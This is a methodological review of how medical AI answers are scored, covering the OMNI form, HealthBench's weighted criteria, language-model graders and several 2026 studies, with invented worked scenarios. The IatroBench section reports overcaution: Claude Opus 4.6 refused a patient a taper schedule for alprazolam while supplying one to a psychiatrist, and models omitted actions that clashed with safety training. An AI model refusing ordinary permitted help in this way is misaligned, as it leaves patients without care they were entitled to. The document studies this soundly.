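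Cornelisse and colleagues drew on 69 publications to write a first draft of the form, with six broad topics each scored on a sliding scale from −10 to +10. A panel of 23 experts, including physicians, pharmacists, psychologists and AI researchers, then commented by email over three rounds. They split the broad topics into ten narrower ones and replaced the slider with four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They removed the neutral option to make assessors commit themselves, and added "not applicable".

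Development ended when nobody objected any more. Cornelisse and colleagues admit that silence may not have meant agreement. All 23 experts were also investigators on the study.

OMNI calls its items domains:

| Domain | What the assessor considers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Facts, current clinical standards and evidence |
| Safety | Unsafe advice; critical actions, follow-up and referral |
| Recognizes Uncertainty | Limits of the evidence; asking for missing information |
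| Completeness | Every part of the request, with the necessary actions |
| Communicates Clearly | Structure, concision and suitable vocabulary |
| Empathetic | The user's feelings; respectful and inclusive language |
| Context Aware | The user's role, location and resources; asking when these are unclear |
| Referencing | Credible sources that the user can find |
| Follows Instructions | Requested format and audience; refusing unsafe requests |
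| Avoids Coerciveness | No manipulation, flattery or attempts to prolong use |

Before scoring, the assessor imagines what an expert would have produced for the same request. For each domain, the assessor starts at "strongly disagree" and moves up only if the output doesn't violate the criteria for the next level. The most serious fault therefore sets the score, which is an advantage over forms that add up points. An answer about back pain that never mentions fever should score badly for safety, even if its advice on exercise is excellent.

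However, the method depends heavily on the expert answer that each assessor imagines. After the pilot, eight of the 15 assessors said they were only "somewhat confident" about forming one. The domains also overlap. A missing warning could lower the scores for both Safety and Completeness, and failing to ask a question could lower those for both Recognizes Uncertainty and Context Aware. Cornelisse and colleagues accept some overlap as unavoidable.

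### The pilot

Fifteen clinicians tried the form in four scenarios. (The article's list of initials names only 13 people, because two pharmacists worked on two scenarios.)

| Scenario | Outputs | Assessors | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions from Reddit, answered by two models and by a user tagged as a physician | 150 | 4 medical practitioners | 6,000 |
| Health images and videos | 40 | 4 pharmacists | 1,600 |
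| Continuing education questions for pharmacists | 40 | 3 pharmacists | 1,200 |
| Letters from an oncologist to a patient's primary care physician | 20 | 4 oncologists | 800 |
| **Total** | **250** | **15** | **9,600** |

Some outputs received clearly different ratings on the form. Images and videos received more than 30% negative ratings in nine of the ten domains. In the Reddit scenario, more than 90% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's ratings were positive in every domain except Referencing, while the physicians' replies received at least 45% negative ratings in nine domains. Cornelisse and colleagues did not intend the replies as a benchmark of physicians' ability, and someone answering a stranger on a forum has little reason to cover ten domains.

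None of the scenarios was a full consultation. The Reddit questions came closest, but each exchange was one message and one reply. An assessor could give a model credit for asking about a patient's medicines, but could not see whether it understood the answer or changed its advice. OMNI also has no item for physical examination, reading a test result or checking drug interactions.

All the assessors were study investigators and had trained in Australia. Cornelisse helped to design the form, rated outputs with it, analysed the ratings and coded the comments. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the ratings of the two assessors who had refined the form and those of the others. All the assessors said they would use or recommend the form again, but because they were investigators, this is weak evidence that outsiders would.

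### Three figures for the same agreement

Cornelisse and colleagues measured agreement in three ways, and the results give very different impressions:

| Measure | Range across the four scenarios |
|---|---|
| Same rating exactly | 30.8% to 53.4% |
| Same rating after merging the two "agree" and the two "disagree" options | 59.3% to 79.6% |
| Gwet's AC2 with quadratic weights | 0.49 to 0.80 |

The first figure treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as a complete mismatch, which is harsh, while the second ignores that difference. Cornelisse and colleagues reasonably conclude that much of the variation was in how strongly assessors agreed or disagreed. Even so, in about 41% of pairs in the scenario with the least agreement, one assessor was positive and the other negative, or only one thought the domain applied.

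AC2 leaves out the "not applicable" ratings and gives partial credit when two ratings are close but different. With quadratic weights, the credit lost is the square of a fraction, which is the distance between the two ratings divided by the largest possible distance on the scale. On a four-point scale, ratings one step apart get 1 − (1/3)², or 0.89. The same one-step difference gets more credit on a longer scale. In *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification*, it got 0.94 when the researchers counted all five grades and 0.75 when they counted only the three that raters had used.

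The trouble is that "disagree" and "agree" are also one step apart. Two assessors who reach opposite verdicts on whether an answer is safe therefore earn 0.89 of an agreement. Suppose two assessors rate the safety of 100 answers, and each of them chooses "strongly agree" 54 times, "agree" 31 times and "disagree" 15 times:

| The two ratings | Answers | Exact match | Match after merging | AC2 credit |
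|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "strongly agree" | 35 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Both "agree" | 8 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "Agree" and "strongly agree" | 30 | No | Yes | 0.89 |
| "Disagree" and "agree" | 16 | No | No | 0.89 |
| "Disagree" and "strongly agree" | 8 | No | No | 0.56 |
| Both "disagree" | 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Exact agreement is 46%, merged agreement is 76% and AC2 is 0.80, all within the pilot's ranges. Yet of the 27 answers that at least one assessor considered unsafe, both considered only three unsafe. Cohen's kappa for the merged verdicts is 0.06, which means agreement was barely better than chance. The three published ranges are not enough to tell whether the pilot's assessors were much better than this at recognising bad answers.

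AC2 also cannot be compared with the kappas from other studies, such as the 0.22 to 0.29 at Penda Health, because the two statistics correct for chance agreement differently.

### What 4,010 comments added

OMNI has a "Key Considerations" box under each domain, where assessors briefly justify their rating. They wrote 4,010 comments, or about 42 for every 100 ratings.

Cornelisse sorted the comments in each domain into themes drawn from the comments instead of a prepared list. Kousa, who had neither helped develop the form nor rated any outputs, then reviewed the themes and how Cornelisse had applied them, without knowing who had written which comment. This is a useful check, but weaker than having two people code the comments separately, because a reviewer who starts from someone else's themes is likely to accept most of them.

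The most common criticisms in each scenario were:

| Scenario | Most common criticisms (number of comments) |
|---|---|
| Reddit questions | Factual errors (40); irrelevant or verbose (35); no references (33); didn't ask for clarification (22) |
| Images and videos | No references (85); factual errors (58); missed or didn't ask about context (54); inadequate safety (46); inaccurate because of an omission (45); visual inaccuracies (43) |
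| Continuing education | Key components missing (73); no references (44) |
| Oncology letters | Insensitive or lacking the patient's perspective (24); illogical or inconsistent structure (22) |

Some of this could not be learned from the scores. A low score for Accuracy in the image and video scenario could mean a false statement, a true statement made misleading by an omission, or a badly drawn organ. These problems need different remedies, and readers can tell them apart from the comments. The comments on verbosity are also interesting after the Rwandan and Kenyan results, because they show that clinicians sometimes object to length when they have somewhere to say so. However, the published total combines comments on the models' answers and the physicians' replies, so readers can't tell whose answers the clinicians found too long.

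In their comments, reviewers also noted faults that no general item covers, such as advice that departed from local guidelines. Fixed error categories like those in CREOLA are easier to count than comments, but they limit reviewers to the kinds of error the designers anticipated.

However, the 40 comments about factual errors in the Reddit scenario came from 600 reviews (150 outputs, four assessors each), while the 58 in the image and video scenario came from only 160. Assessors therefore complained about factual errors in the image and video scenario far more often, relative to the Reddit scenario, than the raw counts suggest. Several assessors may also have reported the same error, or one assessor may have mentioned it under two domains. A missing comment doesn't mean there was no error, since assessors left many boxes empty.

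Ranking themes by frequency also does not show which problems are dangerous. The six most common themes in each scenario, including the favourable ones, account for 922 comments, less than a quarter of the total. If one assessor noticed a lethal dose, that comment would fall outside these common themes, while the 85 complaints about missing references would top the list. Someone has to read the comments for severity as well as sort them by subject.

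### Wording a comment box

"Key Considerations" is a vague prompt. An assessor could reasonably write "good overall, but could be safer", and a developer would not know what to change. The box wording proposed below would produce usable error reports. The example is the woman with a urinary infection who takes methotrexate once a week.

| Prompt | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Copy the words that are wrong. If something is missing, say where it belonged. | "Start trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole today." |
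| What is wrong, and how do you know? | Her medicine list includes methotrexate. Together the two drugs can suppress the bone marrow. |
| What should the answer have said? | Avoid this antibiotic. Choose one that is safe with methotrexate and with her reduced kidney function. |
| If the patient followed this advice, what would probably happen, and how soon? | Her blood counts could fall within days or weeks, with a risk of severe infection or bleeding. |

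The first prompt lets a second clinician find the passage and check the claim without rereading the whole conversation. It also makes duplicates easy to spot, so that three reports of the same error count as one. The instruction about missing material matters because reviewers have no words to copy when the AI never asked a question.

For the second prompt, reviewers give the evidence, which helps when a reviewer is mistaken. The third helps separate errors from matters of taste, because a reviewer who dislikes an answer but can't say what should replace it may only be objecting to the style. The corrections could also serve as draft items for a case-specific checklist.

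The fourth prompt asks reviewers to describe the severity and likelihood of harm in their own words, where the Med-PaLM questions used scales. Written answers are harder to tally, but they show the reviewers' reasoning. If one reviewer writes "mild nausea" and another writes "bone marrow failure", they have noticed different problems. That difference would be hidden if both had simply chosen "moderate harm".

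Reviewers should report each error once, separately from the ten domains, and then tick every domain it affects. That way, they would not have to describe a missing warning under both Safety and Completeness.

The drawback is that a busy reviewer who must write four replies for every low rating has a reason to rate generously. Having to write an explanation may be one reason health workers in the Kano study reported so few errors. One remedy is to require reviewers to either report an error or tick "I looked for errors and found none" for every output, so that they can't skip the question by giving a high score. Brief notes in the first two boxes could be enough for minor errors, with all four boxes compulsory when the reviewer thinks a patient could be harmed.

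Researchers could test the wording by planting known errors in a set of answers. Half the reviewers would get a plain comment box and the other half would get the four prompts. A clinician who had not seen the answers would then try to identify each planted error from the reviewers' reports alone. The researchers would compare how many errors the clinician identified with each format and how long the reviewers took.

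## Yes/no criteria with points, and language models as graders: HealthBench

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians wrote criteria in advance for what a good reply to each conversation should and shouldn't contain, whereas OMNI's assessors each have to imagine what an expert would have answered. A language model decides which of the HealthBench criteria a reply meets. The method resembles the case-specific checklists for acted scenarios, except that criteria can carry negative points and no clinician has to read the replies.

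According to *TheraAgent* (2026), which used part of HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to the benchmark over a year. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations. The model being tested writes only the next reply, so HealthBench does not test whether it can complete a consultation.

### How the points work

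Each criterion is a yes/no question about the reply. Physicians gave positive points to desirable content and negative points to undesirable content. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's scoring rule, which amounts to:

score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points.

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about three weeks of back pain. These invented criteria show how three replies would score:

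| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that fever or leg weakness needs urgent care | +10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks about past cancer and recent infection | +7 | Yes | No | No |
| Recommends staying active | +5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains that most back pain settles within weeks | +3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen, despite the warfarin | −9 | Yes | No | Yes |
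| Recommends two weeks in bed | −6 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **16/25 = 64%** | **15/25 = 60%** | **−12/25 = −48%** |

Reply A could cause a serious bleed, yet it scores higher than Reply B, which is incomplete but safe. If the penalty for the ibuprofen were −11, Reply B would score higher. Negative points improve on checklists that score harmful advice the same as no advice, at zero, but points for good content can still offset the penalty for a dangerous error.

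Reply C shows that a score can fall below zero, but OpenAI appears to report a negative average as zero. In OpenAI's chart of results from the GPT-5 period, GPT-4o scores exactly 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations. If OpenAI had raised each negative conversation score to zero, a few positive scores would have lifted the average above 0.0. Reporting negative averages as zero makes a model that does slightly more harm than good look the same as one that does much more harm than good.

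| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

The last column covers HealthBench Consensus, which uses 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important, each only where at least two physicians confirmed that it applied. These scores have the strongest support from physicians, but they differ little between models. GPT-4o trails GPT-5 by 46 points on Hard but by only 7 on Consensus. The smaller gap may still matter more to patients, since GPT-4o failed the agreed criteria more than twice as often as GPT-5 (11.3% against 4.3%).

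### How OpenAI checked the grader

OpenAI's grader is GPT-4.1. To test it, OpenAI compared the model's judgments of whether replies met the 34 consensus criteria with physicians' judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses the physicians' data, which comprise 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion.

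OpenAI used macro-F1 to measure how well model graders agreed with physicians. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying the criteria that physicians marked "met" and one for those they marked "not met". Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would match 77% of their verdicts, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44 because it would never identify a "not met" criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

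That is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The rate was higher on some of the subjects that matter most for safety, at 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for whether the model should have sought more information. Differences between individual physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while about 82% was specific to the case.

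Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases should therefore help, though missing information and ambiguous wording account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

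A bigger gap is that the check covers only the 34 shared criteria. Physicians wrote tens of thousands of others, many for a single conversation. A grader that correctly judges whether a reply recommends emergency care may still misjudge whether it gives the right dose of an unfamiliar drug.

### The 2026 successor

OpenAI followed HealthBench with *HealthBench Professional*, a version for conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. It covers writing and documentation, medical research, and advice on a patient's care. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each example over three phases, which should catch more of any one physician's quirks than a single review would.

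At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the ChatGPT for Clinicians product and 48.1 on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Newer models have appeared since.

These numbers are not comparable with those from the original HealthBench because OpenAI deliberately chose hard examples. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to make the models fail, and that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. It also notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. The selection probably worked against OpenAI's models, since the examples had to be difficult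 for them, but the conversations came from the same product that got the top score.

The physicians' score of 43.7 is hard to interpret. Physicians also did badly on the original HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that their unaided replies scored lowest in the early tests. When replying to clinicians, they may have lost points for leaving out what a colleague already knows, as the Kenyan doctors may have.

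### Average points and thin coverage

An average also combines points for clinical content with points for more general qualities. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,500 Chinese cases, each with 30 equally weighted yes/no criteria. The models met 60.2% of a set of general criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical content of the case. Someone who saw only a combined score would overestimate how much of the clinical content the models covered.

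The researchers' remedy is a score that gives no credit until a reply meets ten criteria:

credit = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21.

A reply gets 0% for meeting nine criteria, 4.8% for ten, 28.6% for 15 and 100% for all 30. Of the 27,500 replies, 2,608 met eight or nine criteria. An ordinary average would give these replies 27% or 30%, although about 80% of the criteria they missed were specific to the case. In one case, a cancer patient on immunotherapy had suspected lung inflammation from the treatment. All 11 models left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing the side effect, yet they averaged 27.6% of the points.

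Zheng and colleagues put most weight on the gap between the two scores. GPT-5.2, for example, met 52.1% of the criteria but got only 32.9% on the new score. This gap is weak evidence of thin coverage, because the formula would produce one just as wide even if no reply fell below the threshold. An average of 52.1% is 15.6 criteria per reply, and if every reply had met 15.6, the new score would have been 31.6%.

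The new score can also favour an erratic model. Suppose one model meets nine criteria in every case, while another meets 18 in half the cases and none in the rest. Both average 30%, but the first scores 0 and the second 21.4%. Patients would not necessarily be better off with the second.

The threshold was based on physicians' replies to 285 of the cases, which met an average of 10.2 criteria. The median was nine, so at least half of these replies would get no credit. Other physicians graded them, but GPT-5.1 graded the models' replies and was stricter, which made the threshold harder for the models to reach. On a shared sample, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

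Reporting general and case-specific criteria separately would be a simpler way to reveal thin coverage. Neither approach accounts for how dangerous an error is, since missing an emergency loses the same one point as omitting a courtesy. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Five models and six clinicians in Rwanda

Model graders are attractive mainly because they cost less than clinicians. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), the most expensive model cost about 12 cents per reply, compared with $9.17 for clinicians. Rutunda and colleagues estimated that daily checks on Rwanda's community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' fee. At 12 cents per reply, the same checks would cost a little under $2 million.

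The study reused the Rwandan answers that six clinicians had scored on the 11-item form derived from Med-PaLM. All six were general practitioners with three to five years' experience. Five models received the same form, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore answer length. Williams and colleagues counted a model as equivalent to the clinicians on an item if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

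| Grader | Equivalent items, out of 11 | Overall tendency | Odds ratio for a higher score when the answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Close to the clinicians | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | | | 1.20 |

The last column compares answers one standard deviation apart in length. Three of the models favoured longer answers much more than the clinicians did, despite the instruction. All except GPT-5 were also too lenient on irrelevant content, the item that should penalise overlong answers. A developer who trained a chatbot to score well with Gemini as the grader could easily make it wordier.

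Combining the models helped only a little. The best weighted average of their scores matched the clinicians on five items. No model or combination matched them on demographic bias, because nearly every model gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the local clinicians had seen problems in some of those answers. Several models' scores were also further from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda. MedGemma, which had looked fairly good in English, became more lenient and declined the most.

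"Equivalent" here refers only to average scores, so a grader could match the clinicians' average while disagreeing with them about which answers were bad. On individual answers, the mean weighted kappa was 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two models. When the same model graded the answers again, kappa was 0.90. This consistency helps developers compare two versions of a system, but it also means that a model grader repeats its mistakes.

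The clinicians are not a perfect standard either. They favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any model favoured answers from its own family. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sometimes disagree with the clinicians because it is right.

### Does the yes/no format help the grader?

Williams and colleagues contrast their four items out of 11 with HealthBench, where OpenAI found GPT-4.1 comparable to physicians on all 34 criteria. The yes/no format may explain the difference, since "Does the reply recommend emergency care?" leaves less to interpretation than a rating from 1 to 5 for omissions.

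But the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the format. HealthBench's criteria are narrower, not just binary, and OpenAI tested whether the model agreed with physicians as well as they agreed with each other. The Rwandan study tested whether average scores fell within a fixed margin. GPT-4.1 might have failed the Rwandan study's test on HealthBench, and Claude might have done better in Rwanda on OpenAI's test.

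Results from rating scales vary too. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, models rated summaries of patient records on a scale descended from the PDQI-9 and agreed strongly with human raters. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, by Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, models judged whether French medical answers meant the same as a reference answer. This is a narrower task than scoring on most rating scales, but the models' judgments still depended on which source had written the answer. A grader with that weakness could misrank two systems even if it agreed well with clinicians overall.

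A more direct test is to make an answer worse and see whether its score falls. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, took reference answers to HealthBench conversations and changed one critical clinical fact in each. GPT-4.1 then compared the original with the altered version, using one of four kinds of guidance:

| Guidance for the grader | Preferred the original | Tie |
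|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 18.5% | 78.7% |
| General rubric | 27.8% | 70.4% |
| Case-specific rubric written by GPT-4o | 30.4% | 68.6% |
| Case-specific rubric written from retrieved medical sources | 38.2% | 61.8% |

Specific criteria helped, but even with the best rubric, the grader could not distinguish the two answers in more than 60% of pairs. An altered dose lowers the score only if a criterion covers the dose. The test did not include the physicians' HealthBench criteria, so it does not show how often HealthBench would miss such an error.

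### Letting a model write the rubric

Writing criteria takes more of a clinician's time than any other part of this method, so developers would like to automate it too. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* is the largest test of this. Twenty clinicians wrote two rubrics for each of 823 encounters to score notes written by Hyperscribe, and the model o3 wrote a third rubric for each encounter. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and o3's about 2 cents.

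Each clinician's rubric had to pass a check. The clinician first picked the best and worst of three to five notes for the encounter. A model then scored both notes three times with the rubric, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Only 53% of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Clinicians evidently find it hard to write criteria for the quality they can recognise in a note, or else the model often misreads their criteria. The o3 rubrics did not have to pass any such check.

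The researchers then ranked ten notes per encounter with each rubric, for seven successive versions of Hyperscribe, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

| Rubrics compared | Versions 1 to 4 | Versions 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| A clinician's and o3's | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

By the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. This is partly because the clinicians' agreement fell. The notes had improved to a median score of about 95%, which left little to rank. The researchers attribute the rest to improvement in o3's rubrics, but o3 wrote only one rubric per encounter, so its rubrics could not have improved between versions. The newer notes may instead have differed in ways that o3's criteria happened to capture.

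A model also applied every rubric, so these figures compare only the sets of criteria. They don't measure how closely a model's reading of a note matches a clinician's. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work.

Rubrics that produce similar rankings can contain different criteria. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the content of HealthBench's physician-written criteria appeared in model-written ones. GPT-4o's rubrics covered 41% and their own system's covered 50%. A model-written rubric is probably good enough to show that a new version of a product has become worse, but it is a poor way to find out whether a product is safe, since it may omit about half of what physicians thought worth checking.

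### When the grader forgives an omission

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 scenarios, most of them designed so that excessive caution could hurt the patient. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam for three years. His psychiatrist has retired, his GP won't prescribe the drug, and he has ten days' supply left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so he asks for a schedule for reducing the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all five of its graded replies, but warned him not to stop suddenly and suggested places to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked the question, the model supplied a schedule every time.

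Two models graded the replies from 0 to 4 for harm by omission. Gemini 3 Flash applied a rubric directly. Claude Opus 4.6 first marked each of six to eight critical actions as done, partly done or missed, then gave a score. Gemini gave a zero to 477 (86.6%) of the 551 replies in which Opus found some harm by omission.

Gringras attributes this to the rubric rather than to a blind spot in Gemini, because two physicians who applied the same rubric to 100 replies agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Under the rubric, a refusal that directs the patient to help they can reach scores no worse than 1, however much it leaves out. If Gringras is right, a better model or a human reviewer using the same rubric would make the same mistake.

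The rubric probably explains only part of the difference. When Opus and Gemini used the same rubric on 351 replies, Opus still scored omissions half a point higher than Gemini on average. With Opus's longer procedure, the difference was 0.91 points, though on a different sample. More generally, Google's models gave the lowest omission scores, Anthropic's gave the highest, and OpenAI's were in between.

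It is also unclear whether Opus was right. Physicians had scored only seven of the replies that Opus graded with the longer procedure, and Opus was one of the six models being tested. In the alprazolam case, a ten-day schedule is an incomplete emergency measure according to the benchmark's reference answer. Some clinicians would think finding the patient a prescriber was the better answer.

Marking each action separately was still useful because it showed that models omitted more from their replies to patients mainly where an action clashed with their safety training. They gave patients 68.9% of those actions and physicians 82.0%, while the rates for other actions were almost the same (71.2% and 72.9%). But the grader's labels sometimes contradicted its marks. Of the 329 replies it labelled as addressing every critical action, 98 had at least one action it had marked as missed. A program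 could catch such contradictions.

### Scoring the patient's request separately

A reply can be medically correct without answering what the patient asked. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores medical correctness and responsiveness to the patient separately, over whole consultations. Its 996 cases come from journal case reports, teaching scripts and real Chinese online consultations. A language model plays the patient and raises each concern on a list at a suitable moment. In one case, a man who has had surgery for kidney cancer asks whether postponing a scan could delay finding a recurrence, then worries about radiation when the doctor proposes more frequent scans.

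Model graders judge three areas:

| Area | What a consultation needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Clinical decisions | Acceptable diagnosis, tests, medicines, procedures, referral and follow-up, compared with a reference for the case |
| Consultation quality | No concern ignored; no needless repetition, conflicting advice or seriously invented patient facts; no moderately misleading or potentially harmful medical statements; accurate reading of images |
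| Tool use | Orders, referrals and the final note recorded properly and in line with the conversation |

Models drafted the references, and at least two physicians reviewed each case. The clinical decisions area penalises both missing care and harmful additions. A separate item covers the accuracy of what the doctor said, so a false statement and a missing test are scored separately.

For each concern, the grader marks the response as full, partial, off-target, perfunctory or omitted, regardless of whether it is medically correct. This lets a developer distinguish a system that ignores patients' concerns from one that gives them wrong information. The pass mark is low because a consultation fails only if a concern is marked as omitted. A brush-off such as "don't worry about the radiation" would presumably count as perfunctory and still pass.

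To pass overall, a consultation must pass in all three areas, and the best model did so in 23.4% of the public cases. A polite consultation that prescribes the wrong drug therefore fails, but so does one with a badly structured note, so the figure does not mean that more than three-quarters of patients would have received poor care. Claude Opus 5 was among the leaders on clinical decisions, and failures in tool use accounted for most of the overall passes it lost.

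On the separate scores, models that asked more questions and gave longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions, but more of their consultations contained misleading or potentially harmful statements. A total score would have hidden this pattern. Zhu, Liu and colleagues caution that longer replies contain more claims that could be wrong, and that the models did not all face the same cases.

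## How the instruments compare, item by item and study by study

The invented consultation below shows how five kinds of form treat the same mistakes. A 61-year-old man takes ramipril for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, and over-the-counter ibuprofen for a sore knee. He tells an AI that he has felt tired for a week and uploads a blood test showing potassium of 6.2 mmol/L and creatinine of 165 µmol/L. His creatinine was 92 µmol/L two weeks earlier, so his kidneys are working much less well than they were.

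The AI sympathises and asks about his sleep and his prescribed medicines. It never asks what he buys without a prescription, so the ibuprofen doesn't come up. It explains in plain language that his potassium is "slightly high", mentions that his kidney result has changed, and recommends another test in a month. Then it checks that he has understood and asks whether anything else is worrying him.

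*Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults*, a UK Kidney Association guideline (Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), classes a potassium of 6.0 to 6.4 as moderately raised and recommends repeating the test within a day. It suggests hospital assessment if the patient is acutely unwell, particularly with acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function), and recommends withholding drugs such as ramipril during acute illness. A North Bristol NHS Trust protocol is blunter and sends patients with this potassium to hospital if they are unwell or have acute kidney injury. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug, a class that the Renal Association (2020) lists among the medicines to review when potassium is high. The man should therefore be in hospital that day, off both ramipril and ibuprofen, and someone should review his metformin, which the kidneys clear.

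Suppose a second AI is brusque. It asks him about his prescriptions and little else, and it misses the ibuprofen too. But it tells him that his potassium is dangerously high, that his kidneys are getting worse, and that he must stop the ramipril and go to hospital today.

### Five ways to score it

The scores here are invented as well, though a reasonable reviewer could give them. On a general scale of ten items, each from 1 to 5, the two AIs might get:

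| General item | Polite AI | Brusque AI |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting complaint | 4 | 3 |
| Medication history | 3 | 3 |
| Assessment | 2 | 5 |
| Management plan | 1 | 5 |
| Patient's welfare | 2 | 5 |
| Clear explanation | 5 | 2 |
| Structured explanation | 5 | 2 |
| Checking understanding | 5 | 2 |
| Addressing concerns | 5 | 2 |
| Empathy | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **37/50** | **31/50** |
| **Average** | **3.7** | **3.1** |

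The polite AI's dangerous consultation gets the higher overall average. On the five clinical items alone, the polite AI averages 2.4 and the brusque one 4.2, but the polite AI's higher scores on explanation and manner reverse the order. Making those items half the form is realistic, since they make up eight of the sixteen items on TelePACES. With ten equally weighted items, the worst possible management plan lowers the average by only 0.4 points.

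A case-specific checklist, with each item worth 0, 1 or 2, puts them in the right order:

| Checklist item | Polite AI | Brusque AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explores the tiredness | 2 | 1 |
| Asks about muscle weakness, palpitations and passing urine | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about prescribed medicines | 2 | 2 |
| Asks about non-prescription medicines | 0 | 0 |
| Recognises that the potassium needs urgent action | 0 | 2 |
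| Recognises the fall in kidney function | 1 | 2 |
| Stops the ramipril and has the metformin reviewed | 0 | 1 |
| Sends him to hospital the same day | 0 | 2 |
| Explains the results in plain language | 2 | 1 |
| Responds to his worries | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9/20 = 45%** | **11/20 = 55%** |

The gap is only ten percentage points. From the checklist, the developers of both systems would also learn about the question on non-prescription medicines, which the general scale includes in its score of 3 for medication history but doesn't report separately.

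Weighted yes/no criteria, scored as in HealthBench, separate the two more clearly:

| Criterion | Points | Polite AI | Brusque AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends him to hospital the same day | +10 | No | Yes |
| Asks about non-prescription painkillers | +8 | No | No |
| Tells him to stop the ramipril for now | +6 | No | Yes |
| Explains the results in plain language | +5 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the fall in kidney function | +4 | Yes | Yes |
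| Acknowledges his worries | +4 | Yes | No |
| Recommends another potassium test | +3 | Yes | No |
| Describes the potassium as only slightly raised | −9 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **7/40 = 17.5%** | **20/40 = 50%** |

One criterion is badly worded. It gives the polite AI three points for recommending another test, even though waiting a month for that test is part of the danger. The AI would have received no points if the criterion had been "Recommends another test within a day."

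The Cedars-Sinai study has reviewers choose one of four overall grades, so there are no item scores to add up. A competent reviewer would grade the polite consultation "potentially harmful" and might grade the brusque one "reasonable", which is the right result. But it depends entirely on the reviewer knowing that a potassium of 6.2 is dangerous, because nothing on the form would correct someone who also thought it was slightly high.

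An error list for the polite AI would have four entries:

- did not ask about non-prescription medicines (omission)
- called a potassium of 6.2 slightly high (commission)
- left him on ramipril (omission)
- advised a test in a month instead of hospital today (commission)

All four errors are major by CREOLA's definition, because each could change the patient's care. The brusque AI made one major error, the unasked question, and one minor error, its poor explanation. The count of four is a little arbitrary, since another reviewer could list the late test and the missing referral separately and reach five.

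### A separate rule for safety

Three of these five methods add up points, so points for good manners can offset a dangerous omission. The checklist and the yes/no criteria produced the right order only because whoever wrote them gave enough points to the urgent items. Averaging over many patients hides the problem further. If the polite AI scored a perfect 5 in 99 other consultations, its average over all 100 would be 4.987.

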